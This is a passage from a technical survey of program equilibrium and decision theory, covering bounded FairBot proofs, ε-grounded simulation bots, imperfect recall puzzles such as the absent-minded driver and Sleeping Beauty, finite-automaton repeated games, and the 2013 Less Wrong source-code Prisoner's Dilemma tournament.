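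The problem of competing deals arises again in other games with several good outcomes. The natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot still have to settle on one outcome, and Löb's theorem doesn't determine which. This is harder with more players. In the paper's example, three agents who can read each other's code must divide a fixed prize, which they lose unless a majority agrees on the shares. Any two can form that majority, and the paper leaves open which two would and how they would divide the prize.

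## Theory with imperfect prediction and limited computation

The theorems about FairBot and PrudentBot assume that each program reads the other's exact code and can search for proofs without limit. In practice, predictors make mistakes and computers can search for only a limited time. Some of the results still hold with substantial prediction errors and limits on computation, up to thresholds that can be calculated. At least one of the results depends on an open question about the length of proofs.

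### How accurate Newcomb's predictor has to be

Let p be the probability that the predictor forecasts the agent's choice correctly, whichever choice that is. For an evidential agent, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000, because the opaque box is then full only if the predictor was wrong. One box is better when

1,000,000p > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p,

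which means p > 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin is enough because the prize in the opaque box is a thousand times the other one. If the transparent box held $500,000, the threshold would be 0.75.

A causal agent takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is, even when p is 1, because its choice can't change what is in them. The predictor's accuracy affects only how much money the agent expects to get. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, for example, the agent can foresee that the opaque box will probably be empty.

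### Why the source of the errors matters

A predictor's overall accuracy can mislead even an evidential agent. Suppose 90 percent of people take one box, and a predictor forecasts "one box" for everybody. It is right 90 percent of the time, but the opaque box is full whatever the agent does, so an evidential agent who knows the method should take both boxes.

The evidential agent needs to compare the chance that the box is full if the agent takes one box with the chance that it is full if the agent takes both. Taking one box is better when the first chance exceeds the second by more than 0.001, because a difference that large is worth more than $1,000. The lazy predictor makes the difference zero. A predictor with accuracy p for both choices makes it 2p − 1, which again gives the threshold of 0.5005.

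A timeless agent's choice also depends on how the predictor makes its forecast. Suppose one predictor works through the agent's decision procedure perfectly but has a faulty printer that reverses one forecast in ten. The forecast still depends on the procedure's output, so the timeless agent expects $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both, and it takes one. A second predictor uses a personality test that the agent took as a child, and such tests also predict 90 percent of adults' choices correctly. Because nobody has run the agent's procedure, the timeless agent treats the old test result as fixed, like the gene in the gum example, and takes both boxes.

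The two predictors have the same error rate, and an evidential agent would take one box with either, unless it already knew something about itself that made the test uninformative. The distinction between the predictors isn't sharp, though, because a childhood test might detect an early version of the reasoning the adult will use. It is then unclear how much the prediction depends on the adult's procedure.

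### The same calculation for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Let p now be the probability that the other player's move matches the agent's, whichever move the agent makes. An agent that treats the match as a reason for choosing a move should cooperate when p exceeds 3/4, as in the psychological twin case.

The threshold is much higher than in Newcomb's problem because the possible loss from cooperating is larger relative to the possible gain. Cooperating brings 20 more than defecting if the moves match and 60 less if they don't, so matches must be more than three times as likely as mismatches. In Newcomb's problem the corresponding amounts are $999,000 and $1,001,000, so the odds only have to be slightly better than even.

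Again, a high raw rate of matching is not by itself a reason to cooperate. If 90 percent of a population defects, two unrelated members make the same move 82 percent of the time, which is above the threshold, but a member who cooperates will meet another cooperator only 10 percent of the time. A causal agent has no reason to cooperate at any value of p.

### Conditional cooperators that misread each other

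Programs that read code badly face a related problem. Suppose two conditional cooperators each classify the other correctly with probability q, and their errors are independent. Each cooperates if it classifies the other as a conditional cooperator, and otherwise defects. The following figures are a worked example, not a published result.

| Which program classifies correctly | Probability | Payoff to the first program |
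|---|---|---|
| Both | q² | 50 |
| Only the first | q(1 − q) | 10 |
| Only the second | q(1 − q) | 70 |
| Neither | (1 − q)² | 30 |

These add up to an average of 30 + 20q. The terms in q² cancel because defecting raises a program's own payoff by 20 and lowers the other's by 40, whatever the other program does. For the same reason, the average wouldn't change if the two programs tended to make their errors at the same time.

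A programmer might instead submit a program that always defects. The conditional cooperator recognises it with probability q and defects, which leaves the defector with 30. Otherwise the defector gets 70. The defector averages 70 − 40q, so nobody gains by switching to it as long as q is above 2/3.

| | Conditional cooperator | Program that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9 | 48 | 34 |
| q = 0.6 | 42 | 46 |

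At q = 0.9, a programmer who switches to a defecting program loses 14 points a game. At q = 0.6, switching gains 4 points, so both programmers switch and end up with 30 points each, less than they scored before. In a large field of conditional cooperators and defectors, conditional cooperators with q = 0.9 outscore defectors only if they make up more than an eighth of the field.

A conditional cooperator can misread its opponent in two ways. It can reject another conditional cooperator, at rate m, or accept a defector, at rate f. Two conditional cooperators then average 50 − 20m, and a defector averages 30 + 40f against one of them. A conditional cooperator therefore gains nothing by switching to defection when m + 2f is less than 1, a limit in which accepting defectors counts twice as much as rejecting other cooperators. If conditional cooperators never accept defectors, they can reject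 each other nine times in ten and still have no reason to switch.

Duclaux and colleagues study a more general kind of misreading. Each of their programs receives a list of programs that the opponent might be, with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's code. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with is at least α, which they call the program's caution. They took eight simple programs and varied transparency, the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the list removes, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

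Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With α at 0.8 and lists based on how programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread ended up there. With α at 0.5, cooperation required a transparency of only 0.14, or 0.07 if the lists were based on similarities in the code's text. Programs that demanded certainty cooperated only at full transparency. The exact figures are specific to these eight programs and depend on the results assumed for a few matches whose outcomes are unknown. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

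They also prove that some information about an opponent's program doesn't change the equilibrium outcomes. Suppose each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player likes. If neither program randomises, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. This applies when an opponent tests a program on a fixed list of inputs and the program can distinguish the real game from those inputs.

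### Proof searches that stop

If a program searches for proofs of limited length in a sound formal system, it never accepts an opponent it should have rejected, so f is zero. But it may stop searching too early and reject an opponent it should have accepted.

Critch studied a FairBot that cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies cooperate with each other once k is large enough, but defect if k is very small, because no proof fits within the limit. It might seem that they would defect for every k, since each copy needs a proof about the other and both would run out of characters. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

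This happens because the necessary proof grows slowly as k increases. The proof has to mention k, but even a trillion takes only 40 digits in binary. One can write the argument from Löb's theorem once for all values of k, then apply it to a particular k by writing out that number a few times. The length of the proof therefore grows roughly with the number of digits in k, while the search limit grows with k itself, so the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough.

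Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem makes this precise. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and write □ₙS for "the system has a proof of S with at most n characters". Let f(k) be the search limit for each k. Then:

If the system proves that □₍f(k)₎ p(k) → p(k) for every k, there is a threshold above which it proves p(k) for every k.

For the two FairBots, p(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", and f(k) is simply k. The theorem requires the following:

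- The formal system can describe any computable function, writes numbers in something like binary, and allows abbreviations, so that a proof needn't spell out a long formula again and again.
- The system can check its own proofs at a reasonable cost. If a statement has a proof of n characters, the system can prove that it has one, using at most E(n) characters.
- The limit f(k) grows faster than E does when applied to any multiple of the number of digits in k.

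Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed system, in which case any limit that grows faster than the number of digits is sufficient. Duclaux and colleagues could prove only that, in one particular system, E(n) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because the argument applies E only to proofs that are very short compared with k. They verified the result in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof, and proving this bound took about 96,000 of their 159,000 lines.

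Bounded FairBots keep most of the originals' advantages, since no opponent can exploit them and adding a comment to a program's code doesn't change the outcome. A second theorem by Critch covers pairs of programs with different code and different limits, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Each must also raise its limit on proof length for opponents with longer code. If E(n) is proportional to n, an increase of somewhat more than six times the square of the opponent's code length is enough. For an opponent with 1,000 characters of code, that is more than six million characters.

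However, the theorem doesn't establish how large k has to be. It also concerns the length of proofs rather than the time needed to find them, and the number of candidate proofs to check rises exponentially with length. Duclaux and colleagues call the search computationally impractical, and they determine the results of their matches by proving what the programs would do instead of running them.

Critch thinks these programs are a problem for causal decision theory. If two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment, neither move can affect the other, so by causal reasoning each would do better to print "defect". But FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will, so no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it. A causal theorist can still answer, as before, that the useful influence came from the choice of program, which was made before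 anyone read the code.

### Where the limit leaves the result open

With limited computation, PrudentBot fares worse than FairBot. FairBot passes PrudentBot's second test only if PrudentBot can prove that FairBot's search would fail against DefectBot. With unlimited search, PrudentBot could find that proof in the stronger system PA+1. A bounded PrudentBot has to prove within its own limit that another search with about the same limit finds nothing.

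Checking every candidate always proves such a fact eventually, but the proof may be far longer than the search. Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to the question in logic of how long the shortest proof is that the system has no contradiction with a proof of at most n characters. Logicians know that it can't be shorter than some small fixed power of n, but not whether it can be as short as n. Bounded PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies if proofs of failure fit within the limit, and otherwise defects against both. So of the two main programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, FairBot is known to keep cooperating under a limit, but PrudentBot isn't.

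Other matches have a definite result whatever the limit. One is FairBot against a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that FairBot will defect. This program is FairBot with the two moves exchanged everywhere, including in the statements it tries to prove. Duclaux and colleagues show that exchanging the moves throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the programs must make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects, and the other program cooperates and gets 10.

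### Running the opponent with a random stop

Proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible in practice, as Cooper and colleagues point out, but one can still run it and see what it does. The obstacle Howard had noticed in 1988 is that two programs that run each other never finish. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program called the ε-grounded Fair Bot:

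1. With a small probability ε, it cooperates straight away.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against itself and makes the same move.

Suppose two of these programs meet and ε is 0.1. The first runs the second, which may run the first, and so on, but each program in the chain has a one in ten chance of cooperating outright and ending it. The average number of simulations is nine, and the chance of needing 50 or more is about half a percent. The chain therefore ends with probability 1. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies the move of the program it ran, so the two real players always cooperate, however long the chain was.

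Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The end of the chain corresponds to the first round. He shows that one can convert other strategies for repeated two-player games into one-shot programs in the same way, and that the programs inherit properties of the strategies.

The program never rejects its own kind and accepts a defector at the rate ε. With the report's usual payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 70, it can sustain cooperation as long as ε is at most 1/2. When ε is 0.1, a defector averages 34 against it, compared with the 50 it could have had by cooperating, and the program itself averages 28. The program is therefore slightly exploitable, unlike FairBot, though both cooperate with CooperateBot.

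The exact way a program adds generosity matters. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes NicerBot, which estimates the probability that its opponent will cooperate and then cooperates with a probability ε higher. NicerBot needs no proofs, but it isn't a best response to itself. With ε at 0.1, it always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates 90 percent of the time. That opponent averages 52, more than the 50 it would get by always cooperating. Oesterheld's program with the same ε would cooperate with that opponent only 91 percent of the time, and the opponent would average 48.4.

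### Whether different cooperators cooperate with each other

Programmers who want to cooperate can now choose among several designs, and two programmers may choose differently. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, examined what happens when five of these designs meet. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it doesn't cooperate with the other four. Those are FairBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded program and a variant of FairBot that only has to prove that if it cooperates, the opponent will too. Under mild conditions, any two of these four cooperate with each other, and neither player can gain by switching programs.

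FairBot's match with the ε-grounded program needs a short argument:

1. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded program, either outright or by copying.
3. So if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and both programs cooperate.

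The variant of FairBot doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because step 2, with the variant in FairBot's place, is already the statement it has to prove.

The original PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent is certain to defect against DefectBot. It would therefore defect against every ε-grounded program, because these programs cooperate with DefectBot some of the time. Oesterheld relaxes the test to require only proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and the ε-grounded program then cooperate if θ is no more than 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1 and θ is 0.95, PrudentBot defects, and the ε-grounded program cooperates with it one time in ten.

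Oesterheld mostly sets aside limits on search, so these results concern the unlimited versions of the proof-based programs. Critch's theorem gives some reason to expect that the results for FairBot would still hold with limited search. The question about proof lengths is still open for PrudentBot's matches with other proof-based programs.

### Simulating more than one opponent

The random stop works badly with three players. If each program runs both of the others whenever it doesn't stop, the simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues calculate that when the chance of stopping, ε, is 0.1, the process finishes at most one time in nine.

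In their solution, each program first sets how deep its simulations will go. It reads a sequence of random numbers until one falls below ε, and the count of numbers before that one is its "time step". At time step zero, the program acts at once. At any later step, it runs all the programs, including itself, but gives them the same sequence with some numbers removed from the front. This puts them at earlier steps, so every chain of simulations must reach step zero. The programs thus play an imaginary repeated game before making a real move. When ε is small, the number of simulations still grows so fast that the expected running time is infinite, unless the program stores and reuses each result.

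If all players can read the same random numbers, these programs can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the players could jointly reach and that gives everyone more than their threat point. This covers nearly all the payoffs that Tennenholtz achieved, without the fragile reliance on exact copies.

Programs can sustain fewer outcomes when their random numbers are private rather than shared. In one of their examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the other two with nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if two of them do, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. With shared random numbers, two pirates who see the third defect in simulation can both hire lawyers, so the defector gets 9 instead of the 10 from cooperating. With private random numbers, each pirate runs separate simulations, so one may see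 the defection and hire a lawyer while the other doesn't. A single lawyer can't stop a defector, so a pirate who defects three times in four averages more than 10.6 pieces however the others respond.

Running the other player's program more than once can sometimes make up for this. Suppose Ann has $3 and can keep it or send it to Bob, which doubles it to $6. Bob can then keep everything or return $4 and keep $2. The time-step programs can't sustain the fair exchange with private random numbers. But it can be sustained if Bob submits a program that always returns $4, and Ann submits one that runs Bob's program twice, with fresh random numbers each time, and sends the money only if it returns $4 both times. If Ann's program ran Bob's only once, Bob would do better with a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time, which would average $2.25. With two runs, that program averages about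 $1.69, less than the $2 he gets by always returning $4.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, no set of programs can fully cooperate in the pirate game if they use their opponents' code only by running it. The proof assumes that the programs don't refuse to halt as a punishment. Exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain is still an open question.

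## Theory with imperfect memory

LaVictoire gave the programs no record of their past. A complete and accurate record would also have ruled out errors of memory, but that is a different idealisation. Having no record does no harm between rounds, but within a round the same code may run more than once. It runs twice when a program meets its copy, and again whenever an opponent simulates it, as Oesterheld's ε-grounded program does. No run can look up what another did, and the program can't tell which run it is in.

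Game theorists treat this as a case of imperfect recall. They group the situations that an agent can't tell apart into an information set. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) defines an agent as having perfect recall if it reaches all the situations in each information set through the same sequence of information sets and choices, and imperfect recall otherwise. The agent is absentminded if it can pass through the same information set twice in one play of the game.

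A decision problem can involve imperfect recall even if nobody's memory fails. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an interpretation that J. R. Isbell proposed in 1957, in which the "agent" is an organisation that sends the same instructions to many people. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) adds the examples of a program that several users run in different places and a program that someone simulates before trusting it. It treats all the runs as one agent. A tournament program that may be facing a copy of itself fits this description.

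### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's standard example is a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this before he leaves.

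If he can't randomise, he should plan to continue at every exit, which pays 1, because a plan to exit always takes him off at the first. He does better by continuing with some probability p. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the expected payoff is

U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

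Randomising helps only because the driver is absentminded. Isbell proved that for a single agent without absentmindedness, some fixed choice always does at least as well as any random one. The driver needs to act differently at two places where he must follow the same rule, and flipping a coin sometimes lets him do so. Two copies of a tournament program are in a similar position if they gain only by making different moves.

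### A change of mind at the exit

Suppose the driver can't randomise and has planned to continue. When he reaches an exit, it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to have an expected payoff of (0 + 4)/2 = 2, which is better than the motel. But if he would leave at any exit he reached, he must be at the first, where leaving gives him 0. His preferences haven't changed since the bar, and he has learned nothing new, because he already knew there that he would reach an exit.

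The problem remains if he can randomise. A driver who follows the best plan reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so at an exit he should give probability 3/5 to being at the first. If he continues with probability p from then on, he expects

(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p).

His expected payoff is 1.6 if he keeps p at 2/3, but 1.8 if he lowers it to 1/3. Lowering p also makes the 3/5 probability that he is at the first exit wrong, because he would then reach the second exit less often. The only plan he would never change by this reasoning is to continue with probability 4/9. Judged from the bar, that plan has an expected payoff of about 1.19, which is less than 4/3.

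Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), restates the problem with a program that the driver runs at each exit to calculate a rational strategy. He can then carry out the result or replace the program with one that continues with some other probability. If the result is to continue with probability 2/3 and the replacement uses 1/3, the calculation above favours replacing the program. Tournament programs don't have this option, because LaVictoire forbids them to modify themselves.

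### The reply of Aumann, Hart and Perry

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, although he knows that the same reasoning will lead him to the same choice at the other. He should therefore hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed while he compares his options, and then check that the two choices match.

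Suppose that he would continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Passing the first exit is then worth (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2, and passing the second is worth 1. His options are:

- Continue: (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6
- Exit: (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 1.6

The expected payoffs from leaving and continuing are equal, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. If he expected to continue at the other exit with a probability below 2/3, he would do better to continue at this one, and if he expected a probability above 2/3, he would do better to leave. A probability of 2/3 is therefore the only one he can expect to use at the other exit and also have no reason to change at this one.

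The driver's expected payoff still rises from 4/3 at the bar to 1.6 at an exit. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) explains such shifts with a passenger who doesn't choose the route. At each of two exits, the car leaves the highway with probability 1/2. The passenger's probability of reaching the end of the highway is 1/4 at the start and 1/3 at an exit. He would therefore refuse to pay $30 at the start for a ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end, but he would buy one at an exit. Buying at every exit makes an average profit of $5, because he buys a second ticket only if the car has passed the first exit. He isn't contradicting himself, because he values the ticket more at an exit, where he may be further along the road.

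Their reply has two weaknesses. First, the driver is indifferent between all his options at 2/3, so Schwarz (2008), in the unfinished draft *The Absentminded Driver*, asks how the driver can be sure that he would choose 2/3 at the other exit. Second, if the driver can't randomise, no choice passes the test, because at each exit he should do the opposite of what he would do at the other.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, avoids the question by replacing the driver with two agents, either of whom may have to act first. If both follow the same rule, their equilibrium is again 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the new game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. This equilibrium has a payoff of 2, which the driver himself could never achieve.

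Piccione and Rubinstein accept that the driver may control only his present choice, but see no reason he must believe this. They ask why he should not treat a change of mind now as evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances.

Wei Dai drops the calculation at the exit. In his post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, he describes the journey as a program that runs the driver's program up to twice, and he picks the rule with the best average result. That rule is to continue with probability 2/3, or always to continue if the driver can't randomise. One commenter found the method unsatisfying because it gives the correct choice without using any belief about which exit the driver is at.

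### Beliefs about which occasion it is

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) disagree here mainly over Piccione and Rubinstein's question about evidence. A causal driver holds his choice at the other exit fixed, as Aumann and colleagues recommend, while an evidential driver assumes that he will make the same choice at both exits. Both drivers also need a rule for assigning a probability to being at each exit.

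Philosophers debate such rules using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how probable should she think heads is? "Thirders" answer 1/3, because they count wakings, and on average one in three follows heads. "Halfers" answer 1/2, because they give each possible course of events its usual probability, here 1/2, and then divide that probability among its wakings.

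Suppose someone offers Beauty a bet at each waking that wins $3 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If she always accepts, she gains $3 after heads and loses $2 after tails, for an average profit of $0.50, so accepting is the better plan.

- A causal thirder values the bet at (1/3) × 3 − (2/3) × 1 = $0.33 and accepts.
- An evidential halfer assumes that she will accept both times after tails. She values the bet at (1/2) × 3 − (1/2) × 2 = $0.50 and accepts.
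- An evidential thirder values it at (1/3) × 3 − (2/3) × 2 = −$0.33 and refuses.

The causal halfer accepts this bet but makes the opposite mistake when the odds are worse. If heads wins only $1.10, she values the bet at (1/2) × 1.10 − (1/2) × 1 = $0.05 and accepts it, although always accepting loses $0.45 on average. Piccione and Rubinstein use this bet as an objection to halving.

Tails brings two bets, so it has to count double exactly once. Thirding counts it double in the probabilities, and EDT counts it double in the stakes. An evidential thirder does both, and a causal halfer does neither. The same pairings succeed and fail for the driver:

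| Theory | Rule for belief | Probability of continuing | Payoff judged from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | thirding | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| CDT | halving | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| EDT | thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| EDT | halving | 0.667 | 1.333 |

Schwarz calculated the two results for EDT and concluded that anyone who applies decision theory to such cases should be a halfer. This conclusion is too strong, because a causal thirder also arrives at 2/3. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, considers whether we can settle the dispute over Sleeping Beauty by looking at what each belief would lead her to do. The table suggests that we can't without first choosing a decision theory.

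### A causal program that may be the copy

LaVictoire's version of CDT defects against its own copy. Under his rules, however, the program may itself be the copy, and the programmer doesn't collect the copy's winnings. A causal program that takes this uncertainty into account reaches a different answer, as the following worked example shows. The example uses Tewolde and colleagues' definitions but is not a published result.

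In a match between the original and its copy, a thirder gives probability 1/2 to being the original and 1/2 to being the copy. Suppose the other run cooperates. If this run defects, the programmer gets 70 if this run is the original, but only 10 if it is the copy, because the original has then cooperated with a defector. Defecting averages 40, compared with 50 for cooperating. If the other run defects, cooperating averages (10 + 70)/2 = 40, compared with 30 for defecting. The causal program therefore cooperates whatever the other run does.

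The same reasoning applies to a Newcomb predictor that forecasts by running the program. Taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if this run is the simulation, while taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000 if it is the real choice. A causal program that considers the two equally likely therefore takes one box.

Both results require the program to aim at the original's payout even when it is itself a copy or a simulation. LaVictoire's rule that each program aims at its programmer's payout seems to guarantee this, but two human twins who each want their own money would still defect. The argument also fails if the predictor proves a theorem about the program instead of running it, because there is then no simulation that the program could be in. CDT's poor results against copies therefore depend partly on LaVictoire's decision to write the causal program as if it knew that it was the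 original.

### Plans that give no reason to change

Tewolde and colleagues prove that neither a causal thirder nor an evidential halfer would want to change the best plan at any information set. But a plan that neither would want to change can still be a poor one. In one of their games, an agent chooses between L, C and R at two moments it can't tell apart, and may later choose between X and Y. It gets 5 for L, then R, then X, 1 for R at the first moment followed by Y, and nothing otherwise.

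Suppose the agent plans to play C, and X if it gets that far. A causal agent has no reason to change, because departing from C only once never reaches the 5. An evidential agent considers changing its behaviour at both moments, and sees that choosing L or R at random would average 5/4. But an evidential agent can get stuck too. Suppose it plans to play R and then Y, for a payoff of 1. To do better, it would have to mix L with R and also switch from Y to X. It reconsiders only one information set at a time, and neither change helps without the other.

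If an agent has perfect recall, a computer can find its best plan in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. With imperfect recall the problem is NP-hard, even for games with a single information set and no more than three moves in a row. This means no efficient general method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Plans that satisfy a causal thirder are easier to find. They are the points that pass the standard first-order test for a maximum of the payoff formula, so a program can look for them by repeatedly adjusting a plan's probabilities in whichever direction raises the payoff.

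For games with several players, *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) reports that causal equilibria are about as hard to find as Nash equilibria in ordinary games, and that evidential equilibria are generally harder to find. The two kinds are the same if no player is absentminded. A game with imperfect recall may have no Nash equilibrium. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) proves that every finite game still has an equilibrium if each player treats its choices on other occasions as fixed, as in the reply of Aumann and colleagues.

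### Players with a limited number of states

Players can also differ in how much memory they have. In a repeated game, one can model a player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. The machine's only memory is its current state, so it can't distinguish histories that lead to the same state. Piccione and Rubinstein note that one can read this as another form of imperfect recall.

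Grim trigger is a small automaton for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates until the opponent first defects and then defects for ever. It can be drawn as two circles, "cooperate" and "defect", with an arrow from the first to the second. The machine starts in "cooperate" and stays there while the opponent cooperates. When the opponent defects, it moves to "defect" and stays there whatever the opponent does next. It can't count rounds or record how long ago the defection happened.

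Suppose two players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. Defecting in the last round is safe, because the opponent can't retaliate. Both players will therefore defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, so defecting in round 99 is safe too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so players with unlimited memory defect throughout.

Abraham Neyman's *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) proves that a limit on memory can block this argument. Suppose each machine can have at most 99 states. With the usual payoffs, two grim triggers cooperate in every round and get 5,000 each. A player could gain only by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, which would bring 5,020. That takes 99 different cooperating states and one defecting state, one more than the limit allows. A machine with fewer states must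 reuse a cooperating state, and because its opponent keeps cooperating, it then repeats the same loop until the game ends and never defects. A machine with 99 states can defect in round 99, but it gains nothing, because the 70 from that round and the 30 from the next equal the payoff from two rounds of cooperation.

Neyman also covers machines large enough to count the rounds, with sizes up to any fixed power of the number of rounds, such as its square or cube. If the game is long enough, there is still an equilibrium with average payoffs as close as one likes to those of full cooperation. But two machines that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible.

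Ariel Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986) reaches a less hopeful result for a game with no last round. Each player wants the machine with the highest average payoff and, if several tie, the one with the fewest states. That machine must remain the best choice at every stage of the game. Rubinstein proves that under these conditions the players can't cooperate in every round. When two grim triggers meet, neither ever uses its "defect" state, so a player can switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates and get the same payoff. The opponent would then do better by always defecting. Some cooperation can survive if the machines keep returning to rounds of mutual defection, because this keeps their punishing states in use.

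The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about memory. Neyman limits how much memory players have, which can stop them from counting up to the round when betrayal would benefit them. Rubinstein assumes that players try to save memory, which gives them a reason to discard a threat they never have to carry out.

### What the tournament can show without memory

Copies of CliqueBot, FairBot, PrudentBot or the ε-grounded program can cooperate without memory of earlier games, because their only information about an opponent is its code. The spurious proofs that cause errors in naive decision theory don't depend on memory either.

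Code reading also partly solves Rubinstein's problem of unused threats. Removing the threat to defect from FairBot's code turns it into CooperateBot, and a PrudentBot that reads the shorter program will defect against it. The threat is therefore worth keeping even though FairBot never carries it out against PrudentBot. It isn't worth keeping against other FairBots, because they cooperate with CooperateBot. If programs lost points for every line of code, a field of only FairBots might lose its threats as Rubinstein's machines do.

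Without memory, one can't ask whether a program should forgive a defection that may have been a mistake, whether a good reputation could replace readable code, how a program should learn from an opponent's past moves, or whether it should behave differently as the last round approaches.

The tournament also leaves out the value of memory itself. A driver who could tie a knot in his handkerchief at the first exit would get home every time, for a payoff of 4 instead of 4/3, so he should be willing to give up to 8/3 for the handkerchief. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such devices from their analysis too.

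## Contests between programs that could examine each other

Howard and LaVictoire only imagined their tournaments, but in 2013 the Less Wrong contributor AlexMennen ran a real one. Entrants wrote programs for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program received its opponent's source code. AlexMennen published the scores in *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, and many entrants explained in the comments what they had tried to do.

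### The rules in 2013

Each person or team could submit one function in Scheme, a programming language in which code is a list that other code can take apart. The function took the opponent's code as input and had ten seconds to return C or D. Every program played one round against each of the others and did not play itself. Programs could use random numbers and run their opponents' code. AlexMennen banned entrants from copying each other's code, which kept out organised groups of CliqueBots.

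Real programs sometimes crash or never finish, so the rules needed a payoff for giving no valid answer. A program that gave none got what it would have got by cooperating, and its opponent got what it would have got against a defector. Entrants' own calculations imply the following payoffs, with the row program's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
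| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| No answer | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A program that answers gets one point if it defects, plus two if its opponent cooperates. There were 21 entries, so each played 20 games. The winner scored 39, one point less than the 40 each entry would have scored if all of them had cooperated in every game.

### One run and a hundred runs

Margaret Sy won, ahead of rpglover64, who scored 38 points, and THE BLACK KNIGHT, who scored 36. None of the three programs looked at the opponent's code. Sy's program defected at random 80 percent of the time, and the other two in effect defected at random half the time.

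A participant then ran the whole contest another 100 times, which took about a day, and averaged the scores:

| Entry | Official score | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.37 |
| So8res, NateBot | 33 | 32.93 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 |
| caa | 32 | 31.06 |
| Billy, Mimic-- | 27 | 29.62 |
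| Devin Bayer | 30 | 28.75 |
| Watson Ladd | 27 | 28.53 |
| itaibn | 34 | 28.42 |
| Alexei | 25 | 27.21 |
| nshepperd | 25 | 26.55 |
| HonoreDB | 23 | 26.43 |
| CooperateBot | 24 | 26.12 |
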